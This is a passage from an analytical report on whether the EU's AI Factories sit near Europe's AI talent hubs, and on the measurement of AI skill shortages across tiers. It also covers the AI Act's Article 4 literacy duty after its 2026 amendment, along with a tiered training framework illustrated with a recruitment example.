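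Other counts differ. In *The European Union's AI Factories*, her colleagues Lemke and Schneider (2025) found only two sites in or close to major talent hubs, giving Paris and Barcelona as examples. In the Workcode interview, Pal went further than her own paper and said that none of the 13 would be close to any existing talent pool. That claim is hard to defend, since the French site is about 40 kilometres from Paris.

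The most transparent count is in *EU Plans for AI (Giga)Factories* (Kyosovska and Renda, 2025), a study for the Centre for European Policy Studies. It ranks European regions by AI publications, patents and venture capital, and finds that only three of the 13 sites are in the top 20 regions: those in the regions of Paris, Stuttgart and Cologne. Pal's total is also three, but the sites may differ, because Barcelona is missing from this list. The ranking also measures research and investment, not where AI workers live.

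Kyosovska and Renda also looked at job vacancies that require advanced AI skills. Six host regions had more of these vacancies than any other region in their country, though one of the six, Luxembourg, is its country's only region. Of the six, only the regions of Paris and Barcelona had many such vacancies by European standards, although Stuttgart and Cologne also made the European top 20.

The European Commission has since added six sites, and in April 2026 it reported a total of 19 AI Factories and 13 Antennas. In *EU's new AI factories*, Kyosovska (2025) applied the same ranking to all 19 factories and still found only three in leading hubs.

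| Source | What counts as near | Sites that qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Interface, April 2025 | Close to an AI talent pool, undefined | 3 of 13 |
| Lemke and Schneider, October 2025 | In or close to a major talent hub | 2 of 13 |
| Pal in Workcode, undated | Close to any existing talent pool | 0 of 13 |
| Kyosovska and Renda, November 2025 | In a top-20 region for AI research and investment | 3 of 13 |
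| Kyosovska and Renda, November 2025 | In the region with its country's most advanced AI vacancies | 6 of 13 |
| Kyosovska, November 2025 | In a top-20 region for AI research and investment | 3 of 19 |

So most AI Factories are outside Europe's main AI hubs, but the exact figure of 10 in 13 can't be checked. Interface still repeats the figure on its web page without a definition.

### Does the distance matter?

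Pal's two arguments are in tension. If people across Europe can use LUMI without going to Kajaani, a site far from AI workers need not go unused. Kyosovska likewise argues that the mismatch need not stop the factories from serving their main purpose, because people can train models remotely. In the United States, many AI workers are similarly far from the computing power. Many are in Silicon Valley and New York, while Kyosovska and Renda find much of the country's compute in Northern Virginia, Texas, Oregon and Iowa. In Europe, existing equipment strongly influenced where the factories were placed, and nine of the 13 original sites already had a supercomputer from the EU's shared network.

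Remote use could help Europe keep AI workers in places without a supercomputer. Tilde, a Latvian language technology company, used LUMI and the German supercomputer JUPITER to train a language model with more than 30 billion parameters. Access like this could give an engineer in Riga a reason to stay there. None of these studies measures that effect, and a count of AI workers in Kajaani would not show it.

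Distance may matter more for small companies. Lemke and Schneider argue that businesses are more likely to adopt AI when they are near people who develop it. Their favourable example is Paris, where the French factory can draw on a region with more than 12,000 startups and connect its users with investors. But several obstacles they describe would affect nearby companies just as much. Research institutions dominate most of the consortia that run the factories. Companies must also apply for computing time, and a grant lasts at most 12 months, whereas a commercial cloud provider can supply more capacity whenever a customer is willing to pay.

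Technical differences are another obstacle. Kyosovska and Renda report that developers would have significant trouble moving their code from LUMI, which uses AMD chips, to the Nvidia machines in Spain or Italy. If Europe wants remote users to treat its supercomputers as one network, fixing this incompatibility may be more useful than persuading people to relocate.

Pal makes a better objection in the Workcode interview. Even if AI workers moved closer to the factories, she says, they would probably come from existing European hubs, and member states would compete with one another for them. An engineer who moves from Munich to Kajaani doesn't add to Europe's workforce. Public computing power helps the EU's workforce as a whole only if it brings in people from outside or keeps people who would otherwise leave.

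### The Gigafactories as a test

The next round of investment is much larger. On 30 July 2026 EuroHPC JU, the EU's supercomputing body, opened its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The winning consortia will build and run the gigafactories, and public bodies will buy computing time from them. The original deadline was 12 November, but after an extension the call's page lists two dates, 3 December 2026 and 4 February 2027.

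According to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026), the Commission wants at least seven Gigafactories, with up to €10 billion of EU and national money and another €20 billion from private investors. But Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) gives the number as "up to seven" and says the EU has firmly committed only about €1 billion so far. Further EU money depends on the EU's next long-term budget.

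Juijn and Janků, in *Delivering the EU's AI Continent Action Plan*, a response from the Centre for Future Generations, call the Gigafactories the plan's standout feature. CEPS (2025) agrees that Europe needs more compute but says it is "no magic pill" for competitiveness. Lemke and Schneider want to build Gigafactories in promising AI ecosystems, possibly next to existing AI Factories, while Kyosovska and Renda would concentrate them in special zones with efficient, additional renewable energy. If remote access works well, the special zones make more sense for training large models, because electricity is harder to move than data.

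The Gigafactories' size may limit how many top researchers they attract. Open Future lists four sites with at least 75,000 chips each and three with at least 100,000 each, or at least 600,000 in total. Meta alone planned to have 1.3 million by the end of 2025. A researcher who cares most about compute could still find more at an American company, probably with higher pay. Public sites would appeal more to people who need a large machine, but not the largest, and want to do open research or stay in Europe.

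The selection process also offers a good way to test Pal's claim. The European Commission received 76 expressions of interest, covering 60 possible sites in 16 member states, and most of those sites will not get a Gigafactory. Researchers could count AI workers in the winning regions and in similar losing regions, before and after the sites open, and calculate

effect = (change in winning regions) − (change in similar losing regions)

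Suppose a winning region goes from 2.0 to 3.0 AI workers per 1,000 inhabitants, while similar losing regions go from 2.0 to 2.8. The Gigafactory's estimated effect is 0.2, not 1.0, because most of the growth would have happened anyway. The estimate is only credible if both groups were growing at about the same rate beforehand, so the counts need to start several years before opening.

Regional counts would still miss people who move to Helsinki because of a supercomputer in Kajaani. The researchers should therefore repeat the comparison for whole countries, and count arrivals from outside the EU separately from moves within it. They should also ask new arrivals how strongly access to compute influenced their decision to move. The AI Factories allow a similar test sooner. The Commission selected them in three rounds between late 2024 and October 2025, so regions chosen later can serve as a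 comparison until their own sites open.

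## AI skills shortages and the AI Act's literacy duty

According to Pal, Europe has enough software and data professionals but too few AI specialists and too few ordinary employees who can use AI well. She is more worried about the shortage among ordinary employees, which Article 4 of the EU AI Act requires employers to address. Her data give a useful picture of the mix of skills employers ask for, but they can't show how large any shortage is. There is very little evidence that AI literacy training works.

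### Matching vacancies to workers

In *Solving Europe's AI talent equation*, Pal and colleagues compared job advertisements with worker profiles. Lightcast, a labour market data company, supplied 71.6 million advertisements posted between May 2023 and April 2024 in the EU, the UK, Norway and Switzerland. An advertisement counted as an AI vacancy if it mentioned any of 251 AI skills, and about 623,000 did. The team sorted the skills into tiers and assigned each vacancy to the tier of the most advanced skill it mentioned.

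For the workers, they used Revelio Labs profiles from April 2024, sorted into Tier 0 (non-technical roles), Tier 1 (software and data) and Tier 2 (AI research and engineering). These are the averages for the 19 countries that appear in both sources:

| Tier | Share of AI vacancies | Share of AI workers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 22% | −7 points |
| 1 | 47% | 63% | +16 points |
| 2 | 24% | 15% | −9 points |

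The authors conclude that Tiers 0 and 2 are in short supply. However, they compare each tier's share of workers with its share of vacancies. Both sets of shares add up to 100%, so the differences between them must add up to zero. Unless the two sets are identical, this comparison will always show too many workers in one tier and too few in another, even in a country with ten workers for every vacancy.

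Three groups of countries stand out in the study:

| Countries | Tier | Share of AI vacancies | Share of AI workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Poland, Switzerland | 2 | 26–28% | 18–21% |
| Austria, Netherlands | 2 | 32–38% | 14–16% |
| Finland, Czechia | 0 | 49–52% | 18–20% |

Pal and colleagues describe Germany, Poland and Switzerland as hubs where the supply of specialists matches demand fairly well. In Austria and the Netherlands, demand for specialists seems to exceed supply, and in Finland and Czechia the gap is in basic AI literacy.

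Shares can mislead, as in Finland, where the Tier 0 share may be low mainly because the country has so many software and data professionals. The study also calculates workers per vacancy, and by that measure Finland is relatively well supplied in every tier, with about seven Tier 1 workers for each Tier 1 vacancy.

The number of workers per vacancy is

(tier's share of the profile sample × size of the country's AI workforce) ÷ vacancies in that tier over 12 months

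In many countries the ratio is about one for Tier 1 and less than half that for Tiers 0 and 2. Pal later said in an interview that Tier 1 has more talent than vacancies, but a ratio of about one is closer to the better balance the study describes.

The authors warn that this ratio doesn't measure shortage either. It divides the number of people, most of whom already have jobs, by the number of advertisements in a year. Two hypothetical countries could each have 1,000 AI engineers and 500 vacancies a year. In one, engineers change jobs often and employers fill each vacancy within a month. In the other, vacancies stay open for most of the year. Both have two engineers per vacancy, but only the second has a shortage. Lightcast records when advertisements open and close, so the team could have used a better test by comparing how long they stay online in each tier, though employers sometimes withdraw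 an advertisement without hiring anyone.

The comparison also uses different definitions for vacancies and workers, which matters most for Tier 0. A marketing vacancy counts if it lists AI literacy, but a marketing specialist who uses AI every day may not, because the search for workers used AI job titles and mostly technical skills such as deep learning. Some of the Tier 0 gap may therefore reflect workers the search missed. A vacancy is classified as Tier 2 if it mentions an advanced skill even once, so employers who list skills they don't need would make demand for specialists look higher than it is.

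The vacancy data are more convincing evidence of how widely employers want AI skills. Nearly two thirds of AI vacancies were outside information and communications technology (ICT) occupations, although AI vacancies made up only 0.6% of vacancies in those occupations, compared with 4.3% in ICT. Demand also differed between countries, with employers asking for AI skills in more than 3% of all vacancies in Portugal and Cyprus but fewer than 0.5% in France.

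### Which gap matters more?

In the same interview, Pal said that the Tier 0 gap currently worries her more. She argued that Europe spends heavily on infrastructure and top specialists but gives too little attention to the people who make AI useful inside ordinary companies. As evidence, she said that only 13.5% of EU companies use AI. That was the 2024 figure, and it had risen to 20% by 2025, according to the Eurostat data that Velasco and colleagues cite. Low adoption also doesn't necessarily show a skills gap, because some companies may have skilled staff but no good use for AI.

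Pal describes AI skills as stackable, meaning that employers can train people from Tier 0 for Tier 1 work and people from Tier 1 for Tier 2 work. The 2025 study, however, warns that going from Tier 0 to Tier 2 can take years of education and shouldn't be the default expectation. It recommends "horizontal" training instead, in which business analysts or project managers learn to use AI within their own field.

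The two positions are compatible if employers train people for a higher tier only when they are already close to it. A software engineer can plausibly learn deep learning on the job, but a project manager who wants to become a software engineer is changing profession. The study has no data on people going through retraining, so it can't show how many succeed at either. For most employees, horizontal training is more realistic and closer to what the AI Act requires of employers.

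### What Article 4 requires

Article 4 applies to providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and to deployers, which use AI systems in their work. According to *AI literacy*, guidance from the German federal regulator Bundesnetzagentur, it applies regardless of size or sector, and chatbots count as AI systems. A bakery that answers customers' emails with a chatbot is therefore a deployer. The duty covers employees and anyone else who uses AI on the organisation's behalf, such as contractors.

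The original wording in Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which applied from 2 February 2025, required organisations to do their best to give these people "a sufficient level of AI literacy". The Act did not define "sufficient", but it defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms.

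The European Commission's November 2025 proposal, as the Commission describes it, would have required the Commission and member states to foster AI literacy and left only deployers of high-risk systems with a duty to train staff. Parliament and the Council instead kept the general duty on employers but weakened it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, requires measures "to support the development of AI literacy". Organisations need not guarantee any specific level of literacy for any individual, but they must take account of what their staff already know, how those staff will use the system and whom it will affect.

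The original duty required organisations to make their best efforts to ensure sufficient AI literacy, so a regulator could ask whether staff knew enough. The test is now whether the employer took sensible measures.

National market surveillance authorities enforce the duty, according to the European Commission's *AI talent, skills and literacy*, and their enforcement powers began in August 2026. Cabral (2025) notes that the Act sets no EU-level fine for breaching Article 4. However, Article 99 requires member states to lay down penalties for infringements of the Act (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 99 Penalties*), so fines could still come from national law. Civil liability may matter more to employers. The Bundesnetzagentur warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if someone is harmed, and advises organisations to document their training.

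### Three levels of literacy

The law leaves employers to decide who needs to learn what. In an August 2026 brief, Velasco and colleagues, including Pal, offer them a method. They argue that workplace training often concentrates on productivity, but that staff also need to know how AI systems fail and whom they can harm. Buyers of training have no common benchmark for comparing courses, and nobody has a well-tested way to measure what employees learn.

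Their answer is to match training to each person's use of AI and the consequences of that use:

| Level | Who needs it | What they should know | What the employer records |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | All relevant staff and contractors | What AI is, which systems the organisation uses, general risks such as invented facts and bias, and where to report problems | Awareness training or something equivalent |
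| L1 | People who have to use AI in their jobs | The limits of their systems, how to check outputs, legal duties, and when to ask for help | Training on each system, with written reasons for choosing it |
| L2 | People who operate or oversee high-risk systems | How to spot malfunctions and bias, and when and how to overrule the system | A competence assessment and the person's oversight role, reviewed at least once a year |

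The levels are cumulative, so someone at L2 also needs everything in L0 and L1. The brief calls these levels tiers, but they are separate from the workforce tiers, which describe technical depth. A machine learning engineer in workforce Tier 2 may need only L1 for the coding assistant she uses at work. A human resources officer who has never written code needs L2 if he oversees software that screens job applicants.

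### An example from recruitment

Suppose a company of 300 people buys software that ranks job applicants, and its four recruiters also use a chatbot to draft job advertisements. The PDF version of the brief by Velasco and colleagues sets out a five-step process, which the company could apply like this:

1. List the AI systems and the people who use them, including any outside agency that runs the software for the company.
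2. Give each person a level. All 300 employees need L0, the four recruiters need L1 for the chatbot, and the two recruiters who run the ranking software need L2.
3. Train people to their level. The L1 training might cover checking drafts for false claims about the job and keeping applicants' personal data out of the chatbot.
4. Record the training and the reasons for it. At L2, the company should test competence as well as attendance.
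5. Review the arrangements whenever the software or someone's role changes, and at least once a year for L2.

L2 is the demanding part. If the software shortlists 50 of 200 men and 30 of 200 women, or 25% against 15%, the overseers should notice the difference and check whether similar applicants received different scores, perhaps because the software marks down career breaks. They also need to know how to overrule the software. According to Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025), the Commission's guidance makes no exception for systems with a human in the loop. The Commission considers literacy even more important for the people in that role, because they can't oversee a system they don't understand.

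The framework is less clear about managers who receive the shortlist but never use the software. If these managers trust the ranking without question, training the overseers won't help much, so the managers probably need some of the L2 training too. A recruiter who asks a chatbot to rank CVs seems to fit two levels, since the brief puts regular chatbot use at L1 and recruitment screening at L2. L2 makes more sense, because the consequences for applicants are the same as with dedicated screening software.

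For now, L2 training in this company would be more good practice than a specific legal requirement. The PDF describes the Act's separate obligations for high-risk systems as still in force, but the 2026 amendment postponed them for uses such as recruitment. They will apply from 2 December 2027, according to Provimedia's *AI Literacy under Article 4 of the EU AI Act* (2026). Until then, the company's main literacy duty under the Act is Article 4, which no longer requires any particular level.

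### Is the lighter duty a mistake?

Employers now have to show that they made an effort, but not that their staff learned anything. In the PDF version of the brief, which treats the amendment as still provisional, Velasco and colleagues argue that the softer wording reduces employers' legal exposure but still leaves AI literacy without a clear practical meaning. The current web version drops this criticism and says the change gives organisations flexibility while still requiring informed choices.

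In the amendment's preamble, lawmakers justify the change by citing stakeholders who said that a strict duty to ensure sufficient literacy did not suit every kind of organisation and added to the compliance burden, particularly for smaller companies. In *EU AI Act* (2026), AI Campus, a German provider of free AI courses, welcomes the change as a pragmatic adjustment.

The complaint about suitability is fairly weak, because the original Article 4 already let employers take account of their staff and circumstances, so a bakery didn't have to give its staff the same training as a bank. The concern about burden is stronger, because a small company without a lawyer can't easily tell what "sufficient" means and may buy unnecessary courses to be safe. The preamble gives no figure for this cost, so it is hard to judge how much the change will save.

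The brief's own findings also give lawmakers some support, because if nobody can reliably measure AI literacy at work, regulators would struggle to enforce a sufficient level fairly.

### Does the training work?

In the PDF, Velasco and colleagues state that no published evidence shows that any AI literacy programme does what Article 4 calls for. They dropped this claim from the web version but still cite Lintner's 2024 review of AI literacy tests. The review found that the validated tests were made for students and the general public, that few had gone through more than basic checks, and that none had been tested across cultures. Employers therefore have no good way to find out whether the training works.

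Finland's Elements of AI course has attracted more than two million enrolments worldwide, but enrolment figures don't show whether people make better decisions at work. The European Commission has collected more than 40 examples of literacy programmes, but states that it neither endorses nor evaluates them. Copying one doesn't guarantee compliance with the AI Act's literacy duty.

Employers could run a better test at little cost. A large recruitment agency, for example, could train a randomly chosen half of its recruiters first, then give all of them the same invented applications, with errors planted in the software's rankings. If the trained recruiters catch 70% of the errors and the others catch 55%, the training has improved detection by 15 percentage points. The agency should also count how often each group overrules correct rankings, because a course that only makes recruiters more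 suspicious would also raise the share of errors they catch.

Velasco and colleagues want governments to develop validated tests before anyone introduces a certificate. They also recommend a European benchmark for the content of each level, and agreement on which national body is responsible for AI literacy. Britain already gives a government-backed digital badge to people who complete approved short courses. Such a badge helps workers who change employers, but the authors worry that certificates introduced now would encourage box-ticking and untested courses. They are right to put tests first, because a certificate's value depends on the test behind it.

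### Skills for jobs nobody can predict

Pal does not claim to know which jobs this training should prepare people for. *The AI doom list is long. The political answers are still short*, Interface's summary of a Politico article, quotes her as saying there is "no clarity around what job roles will look like in the future". She called the present an "ambiguous time".

In the interview on AI skills, Pal cited a report that the number of graduate jobs was holding steady and that graduates struggled because their degrees did not fit the jobs on offer. She said that many degrees now have AI in the title, but their courses haven't changed.

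Other research suggests that poor fit is at most part of the explanation. The economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI.

Outdated degrees alone don't easily explain why young people have done worse in AI-exposed jobs in particular. Employers may be giving AI some of the tasks they used to give beginners, or they may want skills that universities don't yet teach. Better courses would help much more if the problem is missing skills than if AI is doing beginners' work.

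This uncertainty also affects Pal's advice to train people from one tier to the next. Tier 1 consists largely of software and data jobs, and AI tools are starting to take over coding. In the interview, Pal asked whether Europe should still train people as data scientists and software engineers, or whether those roles will change. Teaching accountants to use AI well in accounting is a safer investment than retraining them as programmers.
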